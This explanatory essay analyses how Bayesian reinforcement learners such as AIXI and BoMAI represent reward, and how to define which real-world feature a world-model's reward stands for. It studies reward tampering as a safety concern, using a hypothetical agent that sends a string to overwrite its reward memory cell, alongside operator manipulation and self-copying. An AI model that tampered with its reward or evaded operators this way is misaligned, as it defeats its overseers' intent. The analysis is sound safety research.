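# Formalising reward as a feature of the world for Bayesian reinforcement learners

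## How a Bayesian reinforcement learner models its world and its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error to collect reward. After each action, the agent receives some information and a number, the reward, from its surroundings. It tries to find a way of acting that makes the total reward as large as possible. Designers use the reward to express what they want done. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a program that writes essays might receive whatever mark a human reader types in.

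Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the methods that dominate practice are model-free. They learn which actions yield high reward directly from experience, without building an explicit model of the world. A Bayesian reinforcement learner instead uses many candidate models of the world at once. It gives each a probability, revises these probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses actions by working out what would follow under the models it finds probable.

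Each candidate has to predict the reward along with everything else, so each is in effect a hypothesis about where reward comes from. Reward might depend on the key an operator presses, or on the value a computer stores after the key press, which is nearly always the same number. Defining precisely what makes a candidate a model of one rather than the other takes some work. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter encountered this problem in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) while designing a theoretical agent named BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and they extended that paper in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Their notation is close to standard in the field.

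### Actions, histories and world-models

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal A$, then receives an observation $o_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal O$ and a reward $r_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal R$ of rational numbers between 0 and 1. Requiring these sets to be finite restricts the agent very little. BoMAI's actions, for example, are strings of text, up to some maximum length, that appear on a screen. A human operator replies by typing another string, which is the observation, and a reward.

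The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The set of possible single steps is $\mathcal H=\mathcal A\times\mathcal O\times\mathcal R$, and $\mathcal H^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of these steps, including the empty sequence.

An ordinary function returns one output for each input. A stochastic function returns a probability distribution over outputs for each input, and a wavy arrow, $\rightsquigarrow$, marks the difference. A machine that tosses a coin, with a dial that sets the coin's bias, is a stochastic function from dial settings to heads and tails. (Kim and Lee write the same thing with a straight arrow into a set of distributions. Nothing hangs on the choice.)

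A world-model is a stochastic function of this type:

$$\nu:\mathcal H^*\times\mathcal A\rightsquigarrow\mathcal O\times\mathcal R$$

A general world-model takes everything that has happened so far and the action just chosen, and returns a probability for every possible pair of next observation and next reward. Because it uses the whole history, it can predict that a remark typed on the first day will reduce the agent's reward on the hundredth. Much textbook theory instead works with Markov decision processes, which assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next.

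A policy is a stochastic function $\pi:\mathcal H^*\rightsquigarrow\mathcal A$ from histories to the agent's actions. The true environment $\mu$ is also a world-model, the one that actually generates the observations and rewards.

A policy has no probabilities for what comes back, and a world-model has none for what the agent will do. Between them they cover both, and multiplying along the history gives the probability of the whole:

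$$P^\pi_\nu(h_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to pull a lever or wait. Under $\nu$, every pull gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 and reward 0 with probability 0.2, and the observation is always blank. The history "pull, 1" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and "pull, 1, pull, 0" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probabilities of all histories of a given length sum to 1, and the probability of each history equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations. These two facts determine a probability measure over infinite histories, written $P^\pi_\nu$.

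### Prior, posterior and mixture

The agent does not know $\mu$. What it has is a model class $\mathcal M$, a countable set of world-models, and a prior weight $w(\nu)>0$ for each model in the class, with the weights summing to 1. (Countable means that one could number the models 1, 2, 3 and so on. In an uncountable class there would not be enough probability to give every model a positive share.) After the history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

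$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=\frac{w(\nu)\,P^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal M}w(\nu')\,P^\pi_{\nu'}(h_{<t})}$$

The policy $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side but does not affect the result. Its factors are the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel, provided the policy gave nonzero probability to every action in the history. The remaining likelihood factors are the probabilities each model assigned to the observations and rewards, given the actions. The agent therefore learns about the world from the observations and rewards it receives, and not from the fact that it chose particular actions.

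To predict the next step with everything it believes, the agent averages the models' predictions, using the posterior weights:

$$\xi(o_t,r_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\nu(o_t,r_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

This is the Bayes mixture, $\xi$. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) includes a proposition that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model. It takes a history and an action and returns a distribution, so $\xi$ can be used wherever a single $\nu$ can. The main difficulty in practice is the amount of computation it requires, and the same paper constructs one large mixture whose running time grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of models.

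A class of two models is enough to illustrate how the agent learns. For now, the only action is pulling the lever. Each pull yields reward 1 with probability 0.8 under $\nu_1$ and 0.4 under $\nu_2$; otherwise the reward is 0. The two models have equal prior probability. The agent pulls three times and receives rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

Under $\nu_1$ that sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Under $\nu_2$ it has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The equal priors cancel, which leaves a posterior weight on $\nu_1$ of 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096), or about 0.57. The mixture's probability that the next reward is 1 is therefore 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4, or about 0.63. Step by step:

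| Rewards so far | Weight on $\nu_1$ | Mixture's probability that the next reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

A reward of 1 is twice as likely under $\nu_1$ as under $\nu_2$, so each 1 doubles the odds in favour of $\nu_1$, from even to 2:1 to 4:1. A reward of 0 is three times as likely under $\nu_2$, so the single 0 cuts the odds to 4:3, which is lower than they were after the first 1.

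Both models treat the pulls as independent of one another, but the mixture's forecast changes with every reward. This dependence on past rewards matters a good deal once the agent starts to plan.

The forecast of 0.63 also belongs to neither model, which is a weakness if the lever really does pay 63 per cent of the time. The mixture happens to be right after three pulls, but over a long run the odds will drift towards $\nu_1$, whose predictions fit such a lever slightly better than those of $\nu_2$. The agent will end up nearly certain of $\nu_1$ and expecting 0.8. More evidence makes its forecast worse because neither model is true. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) says that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is in $\mathcal M$. Since $\mu$ is the real world, including the operator, the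 class has to be enormous. They accept that this makes their agent hopelessly impractical, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, alongside many other candidate worlds.

### Planning with every model or with one

The value of a policy in a world-model is the total reward one should expect from following it:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m}r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right]$$

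The expectation $\mathbb E^\pi_\nu$ is taken under the probabilities $P^\pi_\nu$, and $m$ is the last step whose reward is included in the sum. BoMAI acts in episodes of fixed length and sums rewards up to the end of the current episode. Kim and Lee sum over infinitely many steps and discount rewards by a constant factor per step, which keeps the total finite. In both cases the mixture is itself a world-model, so a policy has a value in it too, and $V^\pi_\xi$ is the average of the values $V^\pi_\nu$ under the posterior weights.

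A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$. An agent can instead find the most probable model, $\hat\nu$ (the maximum a posteriori model), and follow a policy that maximises value in that model alone. BoMAI does this, recomputing $\hat\nu$ at the start of each episode.

An agent that plans with the most probable model, $\hat\nu$, can choose differently from one that plans with the mixture, $\xi$. Suppose that in the lever example, after rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the agent has one step left and can either pull the lever or press a button that gives a reward of exactly 0.65 under both models. The most probable model is $\nu_1$, under which the lever's expected reward is 0.8, so an agent that plans with $\hat\nu$ pulls the lever. Under the mixture, the lever's expected reward is 0.63, so an agent that plans with $\xi$ presses the button.

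With two steps remaining, the mixture planner switches from the button to the lever for its first action. Pressing the button twice has an expected total reward of 1.30. If the agent pulls the lever first and receives a reward of 1, the lever's forecast rises to 0.69 and a second pull beats the button. If the reward is 0, the forecast drops to 0.52 and the agent presses the button. This plan has an expected total of about 1.304, and the tiny gain comes entirely from what the first pull reveals. An agent that knew which model was true would expect about 1.47, averaged over the two possibilities, because it could choose the right plan for each model, while the mixture planner needs one plan for both.

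The policy that maximises $V^\pi_\xi$ takes account of what the agent will come to believe, even though the definition has no separate term for learning, because both the policy's actions and the mixture's predictions depend on the history. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the same effect by treating the agent's belief as part of the state, alongside the physical state. It also shows why almost no one computes the solution exactly. For many priors, the set of possible beliefs is large or infinite, and an agent that keeps learning may never return to an earlier belief.

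Cheaper methods drop this part of the calculation, and the term "certainty equivalent" covers two ways of doing so. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) it refers to an agent that averages over its current beliefs but plans as if they would never change. That agent presses the button twice. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) it refers to an agent that takes one best guess at the environment and optimises for that, which is nearer to planning with $\hat\nu$. Such agents usually add some random actions so as not to settle too early, and the paper warns that they may still take exponentially long to find the best policy, since random actions do not go looking for the information that matters. (A single world-model can contain uncertainty of its own, given that a mixture is a world-model too, and a planner would then value information about whatever that one model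 leaves open. It would still ignore its doubts about the model itself.)

BoMAI makes up for the loss with a separate exploration rule. In some episodes a human mentor picks the actions, and the probability of such an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ is in the class, the predictions of $\hat\nu$ approach the true probabilities for the actions taken by both the agent's own policy and the mentor's. Planning with a single model therefore does little harm in the long run, at least on the paths these two policies follow. It also makes the meaning of reward easier to study, because one can ask what that model's rewards stand for. A mixture planner uses every model with appreciable weight, and rewards may stand for different things in different models.

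### AIXI

The best-known Bayesian reinforcement learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book. Its model class contains all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Its prior favours simple environments, with the weight of $\nu$ shrinking as $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The usual class also includes programs that may stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities can sum to less than one. AIXI is the optimal policy in the resulting mixture. Nobody can run AIXI, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) classes its actions as limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as "dualistic", since the agent stands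 outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels for actions, observations and rewards. The choice of prior can still do harm, even with such a large model class. According to a theorem in *AIXIjs* (2017), for any computable policy there is a universal mixture in which that policy's next action is the uniquely best one, for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. AIXI is still the reference point for theory, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

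### Reward as an output symbol

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another. BoMAI's world-models are also Turing machines. A decoding function turns the bits that a machine writes on its tape between one action and the next into an observation and a reward.

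Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's model as a black box because it need not include any representation of the world's state that a person would recognise. They therefore do not count on being able to look inside it to see where the bits came from. For example, one program could simulate a room in which a person presses a key, while another could compute exactly the same probabilities by arithmetic that resembles nothing in the room. An agent would act identically with either program, because both compute the same stochastic function and planning uses only that function.

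Yet the same authors need to talk about what models are models of. They write that AIXI's class contains models that correspond to the hypothesis that the agent's reward depends on which key someone presses on a particular computer, and that this hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. The word "correspond" is the difficulty, because a world-model takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over $\mathcal O\times\mathcal R$, and that description contains no keys, computers or operators.

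The agent cannot always tell the candidate models apart by their track records. When the operator gives a reward of 1, the computer stores a 1. The class contains a model on which the world outputs the reward that the operator gives, and another on which it outputs the reward that the computer has stored. If no one has ever tampered with the memory, both can fit everything the agent has seen, but they predict different rewards for actions that would lead to tampering. An agent that plans with the second model may expect reward from those actions, while an agent that plans with the first expects none.

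The difference is obvious in plain words, but neither description has a formal meaning yet, because a model outputs symbols and an operator giving a reward is a physical event. To connect them, we need to define a real-world feature, which is a quantity that the state of the world determines, and give a rule for when the rewards a model outputs count as that quantity.

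## What it means for a world-model to tie reward to a feature of the world

The natural way to tell the two hypotheses apart is by what causes the reward, which is the operator's key press under one and the contents of the computer's memory under the other. Cohen and colleagues need a similar causal statement about BoMAI, which shares a sealed room with its operator during each episode. Roughly, they want to show that BoMAI eventually plans with a model in which an episode's rewards are not effects of anything the agent's actions caused outside the room. They point out that this rough statement contains a type error.

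Programmers use that term when someone applies an operation to the wrong kind of object, for instance by dividing a word by three. Causation holds between events, and the reward a world-model outputs is only a symbol. The function would return the same probabilities if the room, the key and the operator had never existed, so none of them can be a cause of what it returns. (Running the function on a computer is an event, of course, and has causes such as an electricity supply, but nobody is asking about those.)

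A world-model may contain no recognisable key to what its parts represent, so Cohen and colleagues compare its outputs with quantities in the world instead of examining its internals. If the model's rewards exactly match how some quantity would behave, whatever the agent did, it counts as a model of that quantity. We can then ask what causes that quantity.

The learner never makes this comparison. BoMAI calculates with $\nu$ and doesn't need information about what $\nu$ models. The definitions are for people who want to prove results about how such a learner will behave.

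### Features, timing and matching

Cohen and colleagues start with the world. A real-world feature is a partial function from the state of the real world to the numbers between 0 and 1:

$$F:\mathcal S\rightharpoonup[0,1]$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and the half-headed arrow means the function is partial. Given a complete state of the world, $F$ returns a number, such as the fraction of charge left in the operator's phone or the fraction of the sky over Canberra covered by cloud. A feature need not have anything to do with reward. Cohen and colleagues compare a feature to a random variable, which is a function from the outcomes of a chance process to numbers. The total of two dice, for example, is a function of how they land. For a feature, the outcomes are states of the world.

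A partial function may have no value for some inputs, as $1/x$ has none at 0. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues used an ordinary function, which must return a number for every possible configuration of the world. This works for cloud cover, which always has a value, but not for "the reward the operator enters", because most of the time the operator enters nothing. With a partial function, the feature can have a value only at the instant the operator presses the key.

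A world-model outputs one reward per action, so comparing reward with a feature $F$ requires exactly one value of $F$ per action. Cohen and colleagues call a feature properly timed if it has a value at some moment between any two consecutive actions, under every possible infinite sequence of actions. They write $F_t$ for its value at the first such moment after the action $a_t$.

Some quantities that sound suitable fail this rule or give the wrong number under it. For example, a memory cell always holds something, so if the feature is "the number in the cell", it has a value immediately after the agent acts, before the operator has typed anything. $F_t$ is then the previous step's reward. To give the intended number, the feature must be defined only when the agent's program reads the cell, which is possible with a partial function.

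"The key the operator pressed" has a different problem. If the operator opens the door before an episode ends, the system fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and no one presses a key on those steps. Even one sequence of actions that drove the operator out of the room would therefore leave the feature without a value, unless we define it as 0 on the steps the system fills in. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using as their example the value of whatever reward BoMAI has received since its last action.

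The remaining definition connects models to features. A world-model $\nu$ models a properly timed feature $F$ with its reward output if, for every infinite action sequence $\alpha$ and every step $t$, the reward that $\nu$ outputs at step $t$ has the same distribution as $F_t$ has in the real world when the agent takes those actions. In symbols,

$$P\big(F_t=x\mid \mathrm{do}(\alpha_{1:t})\big)=\nu\big(r_t=x\mid \alpha_{1:t}\big)\qquad\text{for all }\alpha,\ t\text{ and }x.$$

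The "do" means that the agent carries out these actions regardless of what it would have chosen. For the right-hand side, one feeds the same actions to $\nu$ and averages over everything else it might have output along the way, namely the observations and the earlier rewards. (Since a model's rewards come from the finite set $\mathcal R$, only features whose values lie in that set can match exactly. Cloud cover would need rounding.)

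### The key and the memory cell

Suppose an operator reads each of the agent's answers and presses 1 or 0. The computer stores the number in a memory cell, and the agent's program reads the cell just before it picks its next action. If the agent sends an ordinary answer, the operator presses 1 seven times out of ten. The agent can instead send a string of characters that triggers a fault in the display software. The operator sees gibberish and presses 0, and the fault then overwrites the cell with a 1.

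Let $F^{\text{key}}$ be the number the operator presses and $F^{\text{cell}}$ the number in the cell when the program reads it. The model $\nu_{\text{key}}$ outputs rewards according to the operator's habits, and $\nu_{\text{cell}}$ according to the cell. Each entry below is the probability of a 1.

| Action | $F^{\text{key}}$ | $F^{\text{cell}}$ | Reward in $\nu_{\text{key}}$ | Reward in $\nu_{\text{cell}}$ |
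|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Peculiar string | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the definition, $\nu_{\text{key}}$ models $F^{\text{key}}$ but not $F^{\text{cell}}$, because the two features differ on every sequence that contains the peculiar string. An agent that plans with $\nu_{\text{cell}}$ sends the string, while one that plans with $\nu_{\text{key}}$ has no reason to.

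The match must hold under all action sequences because what the agent does next depends on what its model predicts for actions it has not tried. If the definition required a match only on the actions the agent has taken, and the agent had only ever sent ordinary answers, both models would count as modelling both features. The phrase "models the key" would then not distinguish the agent that sends the string from the one that doesn't.

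Under this definition, two features therefore differ only as far as the agent's possible actions make their distributions differ. If an engineer secured the memory so that no string of characters the agent could output would affect the cell, and the computer always stored the operator's number correctly, every model of the key would also be a model of the cell.

The original pair of models in the 2019 paper involves longer delays. One, $\nu^\star$, simulates the world until the simulated operator enters an observation and a reward, and outputs those. The other, $\nu^\dagger$, runs its simulation for another year and outputs whatever number the computer's memory then holds for that step. Cohen and colleagues take the operator's entry as the truth, so $\nu^\star$ is identical to the true environment, and so is $\nu^\dagger$ if nobody tampers with the memory. Cohen mentions in the discussion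 under his 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took him months to notice $\nu^\dagger$.

What the cell will hold in a year may depend on actions the agent has not yet taken, but $\nu^\dagger$ has to output today's reward now. The program for $\nu^\dagger$ therefore also simulates BoMAI, guesses the coming actions, and rewinds the simulation whenever a guess turns out wrong. The state of the world between today's action and the next one does not determine what the cell will hold in a year, so the cell's future contents do not seem to qualify as a properly timed feature. The 2019 definition could cover $\nu^\dagger$ because it had no timing rule and allowed the match to be conditional on a set of real-world events.

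Under the 2021 definitions, $\nu^\dagger$ appears to be one of the models that, as Cohen and colleagues put it, may not model anything recognisable at all. Tampering from outside is still a concern, because the operator has time to leave and come back between the last action of one episode and the first action of the next. A feature that takes its value at the end of that interval can depend on whatever has happened to the cell in the meantime.

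### Maximising reward and maximising the feature

Cohen and colleagues say that when $\nu$ models $F$, maximising reward within $\nu$ is identical to maximising $F$ in the real world. The inference from "this agent plans with a model of the key" to "this agent will try to get the key pressed" depends on this claim. Neither paper proves it, and it is true for some ways of acting and false for others.

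It is true when the agent fixes its whole list of actions in advance. If the list is $\alpha$ and the agent counts rewards up to step $m$, then

$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\;\Big|\;\alpha\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^m\mathbb E_\nu[r_t\mid\alpha_{1:t}]=\sum_{t=1}^m\mathbb E[F_t\mid \mathrm{do}(\alpha_{1:t})]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m F_t\;\Big|\;\mathrm{do}(\alpha)\Big].$$

The outer equalities hold because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. The middle equality holds because two quantities with the same distribution have the same mean. For example, three ordinary answers have an expected total of 2.1 in $\nu_{\text{key}}$, and the expected number of actual presses of the 1 key is also 2.1. The best list in $\nu$ is therefore also the best list for $F$. Choosing between lists at random does not change this, provided the agent's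 random choice is independent of what it sees.

The definition compares the reward at each step with $F_t$ under a fixed sequence of actions, after averaging over the observations. It does not constrain how reward relates to what the agent has observed. A policy, however, chooses each action based on the history so far, and if it reacts to observations, its expected reward can depend on that relationship.

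The claim fails for the following two-step model $\nu$. After any first action, $\nu$ shows a coin that is heads or tails with equal probability and outputs a reward of 0. The agent then says "heads" or "tails", and $\nu$ outputs a reward of 1 if the word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

If the pair of actions is fixed and the second is "heads", the reward at the second step is 1 exactly when the coin came up heads, which has probability 0.5. The same goes for "tails". So the reward at the second step is a fair coin toss under every fixed list of actions.

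Now let $F$ be 0 after the agent's first action. After the second, let it be 1 or 0 depending on a fair coin flipped by a machine that the agent cannot affect. $F$ also has a fair coin's distribution at the second step under every fixed list, so $\nu$ models $F$. The best policy in $\nu$ is to repeat whatever $\nu$'s coin showed, which earns a reward of 1 every time. But no policy can raise the expected value of $F$ above 0.5.

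Repeating the coin still maximises $F$, but only because every policy does. Suppose instead that the world really does show the agent a fair coin, and that $F$ is 1 at the second step when the agent's word fails to match the coin. Under any fixed word, $F$ is again a fair toss, so the same $\nu$ models this feature as well. But the best policy in $\nu$ is to repeat the coin, which now always gives $F$ its lowest possible value.

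| Policy for the second action | Expected reward in $\nu$ | Expected $F$ if $F$ is the distant coin | Expected $F$ if $F$ is 1 for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat the coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The definition examines only the top two rows, which agree across the table. The policies an intelligent agent would consider are in the other two rows.

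The repair is to compare observations and the feature together. For every action sequence, the whole sequence of observations and values of $F$ in the world should have the same joint distribution as the whole sequence of observations and rewards in $\nu$:

$$P\big(o_{1:t},F_{1:t}\mid \mathrm{do}(\alpha_{1:t})\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},\alpha_k)\qquad\text{with } r_k=F_k.$$

Both false matches now fail because, in $\nu$, if the coin shows heads and the agent says "heads", the reward is certain to be 1, while the distant coin lands heads only half the time and the mismatch feature is certain to be 0.

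Joint matching is also enough to make the claim true. A history's probability is a product of the policy's factors and the environment's factors. The policy's factors are the same in $\nu$ and in the world, and joint matching makes the environment's factors the same too. Every history therefore has the same probability in both, so every policy has the same expected total.

This argument assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* states that BoMAI makes this assumption when it plans. An operator who read the agent's code and rewarded it for what it would have done in other circumstances would violate the assumption. The equivalence can also fail because of the agent's memory. In $\nu$, the past rewards in the history are values of $F$, but in the world the agent's record contains the rewards its program read. After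 the peculiar string has overwritten the cell, the record contains a 1 where the operator pressed 0, and a policy that reacts to past rewards may then act differently from how it would in $\nu_{\text{key}}$. The equivalence holds for policies that react only to observations, or for as long as the recorded rewards are the values of $F$.

The stronger definition still covers the case that Cohen and colleagues most need. The true environment $\mu$ has, by definition, the same joint distribution of observations and rewards as the world, so it still models the reward that BoMAI receives. The stronger definition excludes accidental matches. This also matters for their later notion of a benign model, because a model could otherwise count as benign by matching an irrelevant coin.

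### How exact the match has to be

The definition is very demanding because it requires distributions to be identical. If the operator presses 1 for 70.1 per cent of ordinary answers, a model with a probability of 70 per cent does not model the key. If a stray particle flips the stored bit once in a billion steps, and turns a 1 into a 0 slightly more often than the reverse, then $\nu_{\text{key}}$ does not model the cell, even for an agent that never tampers with anything. A learner that works from finite evidence will usually hold slightly wrong models, and on a strict reading such a model may not model any feature its designers would recognise.

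One remedy is to allow a small error $\varepsilon$. A standard measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It does not work to require that, for each fixed list of actions, the joint distribution in $\nu$ be within $\varepsilon$ of the one in the world. A version of the coin example with more sides shows why.

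Suppose the agent sees a random password, drawn evenly from a million possibilities, and then types one. In $\nu$ the reward is 1 if it types the password it saw. In the world it sees passwords in the same way, but $F$ is always 0. For any fixed list of actions, $\nu$ and the world differ only in the one case in a million where the typed word was the password, so the distance between them is 0.000001. But a policy that copies the password has an expected reward of 1 in $\nu$ and gets nothing in the world. So approximate agreement on fixed lists, unlike exact agreement, does not carry over to policies that react to what the agent sees.

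An approximate definition therefore has to limit the error for each policy. Elsewhere in the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues call a model $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy if, given the history and the policy, its probabilities for all future events are within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from the truth. One could require the same closeness for all policies, with $F$ in place of the reward received. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy's expected total reward over $m$ steps in $\nu$ would then be within $m\varepsilon$ of its expected total of $F$ in the world. The best policy in $\nu$ could fall short of the best policy for $F$ by at most $2m\varepsilon$, because $\nu$ may overestimate the first policy's total by $m\varepsilon$ and underestimate the second's by as much. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.2 out of a possible 100.

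Exactness also presupposes that the world contains exact probabilities. In a deterministic world, each list of actions would lead to one definite sequence of key presses. A model would then model the key only if it correctly predicted every press with certainty, so an excellent forecaster that gave a press a 70 per cent chance would not qualify. Cohen discusses a related problem in the forum discussion, in a passage he labels "Epistemic status: shady". His theorems concern models that match objective probabilities, and he suggests that for a learner with limited computing power, one might instead treat as objective the best approximation to those probabilities that a program can produce in $k$ steps of computation. He was not discussing the definition of a feature, but if his suggestion were applied to it, a model would model the key if it matched the best $k$-step forecast of the key. That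 seems closer to what people mean when they call a weather model a model of the weather, though what a model is a model of would then depend on the choice of $k$.

### Too weak and too strong

A commenter on the forum raised two opposing objections to an assumption built on the definition in 2019 by Cohen and colleagues. They assumed that if a model predicts very accurately on-policy, that is, for the actions that the agent or its human mentor takes, then a short English sentence without branching instructions can describe its on-policy behaviour only as simulating some real-world feature $X$ given the actions, where $X$ has had the same distribution as the operator's entries in the past.

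The commenter thought this assumption might be too weak. What the operator enters and what the memory register holds a year later have also had the same distribution in the past, so the assumption does not exclude the memory feature. Cohen agreed, but replied that it was never supposed to exclude models of the memory, and that a separate part of the argument, about how much computation they require, excludes them.

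The same commenter thought the assumption might also be too strong. The commenter expected there to be features arbitrarily close to the operator's entry but not identical to it. A model of one of those would be accurate enough to fall under the assumption while matching the wrong feature. Cohen agreed that such features exist but argued that they cause no trouble, because there are only finitely many short English sentences.

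His reply works for the assumption as he had written it. Among finitely many descriptions, each one that does not fit exactly is off by some positive amount, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ excludes them all. But the reply depends on the descriptions being in English, and by 2020 Cohen and colleagues had replaced this part of their argument with one about how much memory different models need. The 2021 definition of a feature admits any partial function and does not mention sentences. One such function is "the key, unless a certain atom decays within the next second", which, with a suitable choice of atom, differs from the key about as rarely as one likes.

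The objection about closeness therefore applies to the newer definition in a changed form. When the definition requires an exact match, similar features cause no problem, because a model that matches the key exactly does not match a feature with even a slightly different distribution. Once the definition tolerates an error, a model of the key is also a model of every feature within that error. I think this does little harm to planning, because the bound of $2m\varepsilon$ applies to each of those features, but the phrase "the feature that this model models" no longer identifies a single feature.

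The commenter also asked whether "simulating $X$" meant the same as associating reward with $X$, the 2019 name for modelling. Cohen answered that the two differ in the actions they cover. A model associates reward with $X$ if the distributions agree under all action sequences, and it simulates $X$ on-policy if they agree for the sequences the policies in question produce. In the example above, $\nu_{\text{cell}}$ simulates the key as long as the agent sends only ordinary answers, but it does not associate reward with the key.

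### Several features for one model

Even with exact matching, a model corresponds to many features. The definition compares distributions, not individual outcomes, so a model of one fair coin is a model of every fair coin. Joint matching narrows the set when the agent has seen the coin, but two coins it never sees remain interchangeable.

If two features both match $\nu$ jointly, the choice between them does not matter for planning, because every policy has the same expected total of each and the agent would behave the same whichever it was said to maximise. The choice can still matter for questions about causes. Suppose that a fair coin lies face down inside the room, and another lies face down outside, where an accomplice turns it over whenever the agent's message tells him to. The outside coin's final position depends on what the agent does, but turning over an unseen fair coin leaves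 it fair, so both coins have the same distribution under every action sequence. A model of the inside coin is therefore also a model of the outside one, although the agent's actions affect only the outside coin. The agent gains nothing by sending the message, because doing so does not change any probability relevant to its reward.

Other features match only until something makes them differ. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asked whether the agent might write something that led people to run more copies of it, in the hope that "the current run" would turn out to be one of the well-rewarded copies. Cohen answered that one could build a world-model in which the reward is whatever a randomly chosen running instance of the algorithm receives. While only one instance exists, that equals the agent's own reward. He compared the model to $\nu^\dagger$, because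 making more copies would require the operator to leave the room, and added that the evidence would rule it out if two instances ever received different observations or rewards. Under the definition, it is a model of a different feature from the start, because some action sequence would lead to a second copy with a different reward.

### The undefined state of the world

All of these definitions depend on the set $\mathcal S$, but Cohen and colleagues do not say what it contains. In 2019 they wrote that what counts as a configuration of the world is a metaphysical question outside the paper's scope, and in 2021 they again assumed that the states form a well-defined set. They remark that constructing even a simple properly timed feature with mathematical precision would be an enormous project, and that for their purposes the construction only needs to be possible in principle.

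This seems reasonable for the key and the cell, since any sensible account of the world's state will include whether a finger is on a key and what charge a memory cell holds. It is less certain for other features. "The reward BoMAI has received since its last action" refers to the past, and the arrangement of particles at an instant might no longer contain that information. So either the present state must contain some trace of what happened, or the word "state" must cover the world's history as well.

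The definition also needs laws, or at least facts about chances, that specify how states follow one another under each sequence of actions. A list of states is not enough, because the definition refers to the distribution that $F_t$ would have if the agent took actions that it will never take. The world runs only once, so no one can obtain these distributions from the record of what happened. A proof can still use them, but an engineer could not establish that a model models the key by testing the model's outputs against past key presses.

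It is also unclear how to treat actions that put an end to the agent. The timing rule covers every possible infinite sequence of actions. If some message would lead the operator to smash the computer, there would be no further actions and no reading of the memory cell, so it is unclear whether sequences that begin with that message count as possible. If they do not, the rule does not cover what follows the message, and if they do, a feature such as $F^{\text{cell}}$ is not properly timed and no model can model it. For their safety result, Cohen and colleagues assume that no one has tampered with the computer running the algorithm, and they say all results in computer science share this assumption. But the definition ranges over states of the world, and the world includes the computer and its memory cell.

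## Why past rewards do not show which feature is being rewarded

As long as the agent has never done anything that makes the key and the memory cell differ, its record contains nothing that bears on the choice between the two models. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Divide the posterior weight of one model by that of the other, and the shared denominator and the policy's factors cancel:

$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{cell}}\mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu_{\text{key}}\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\nu_{\text{cell}})}{w(\nu_{\text{key}})}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\frac{\nu_{\text{cell}}(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)}{\nu_{\text{key}}(o_k,r_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)}$$

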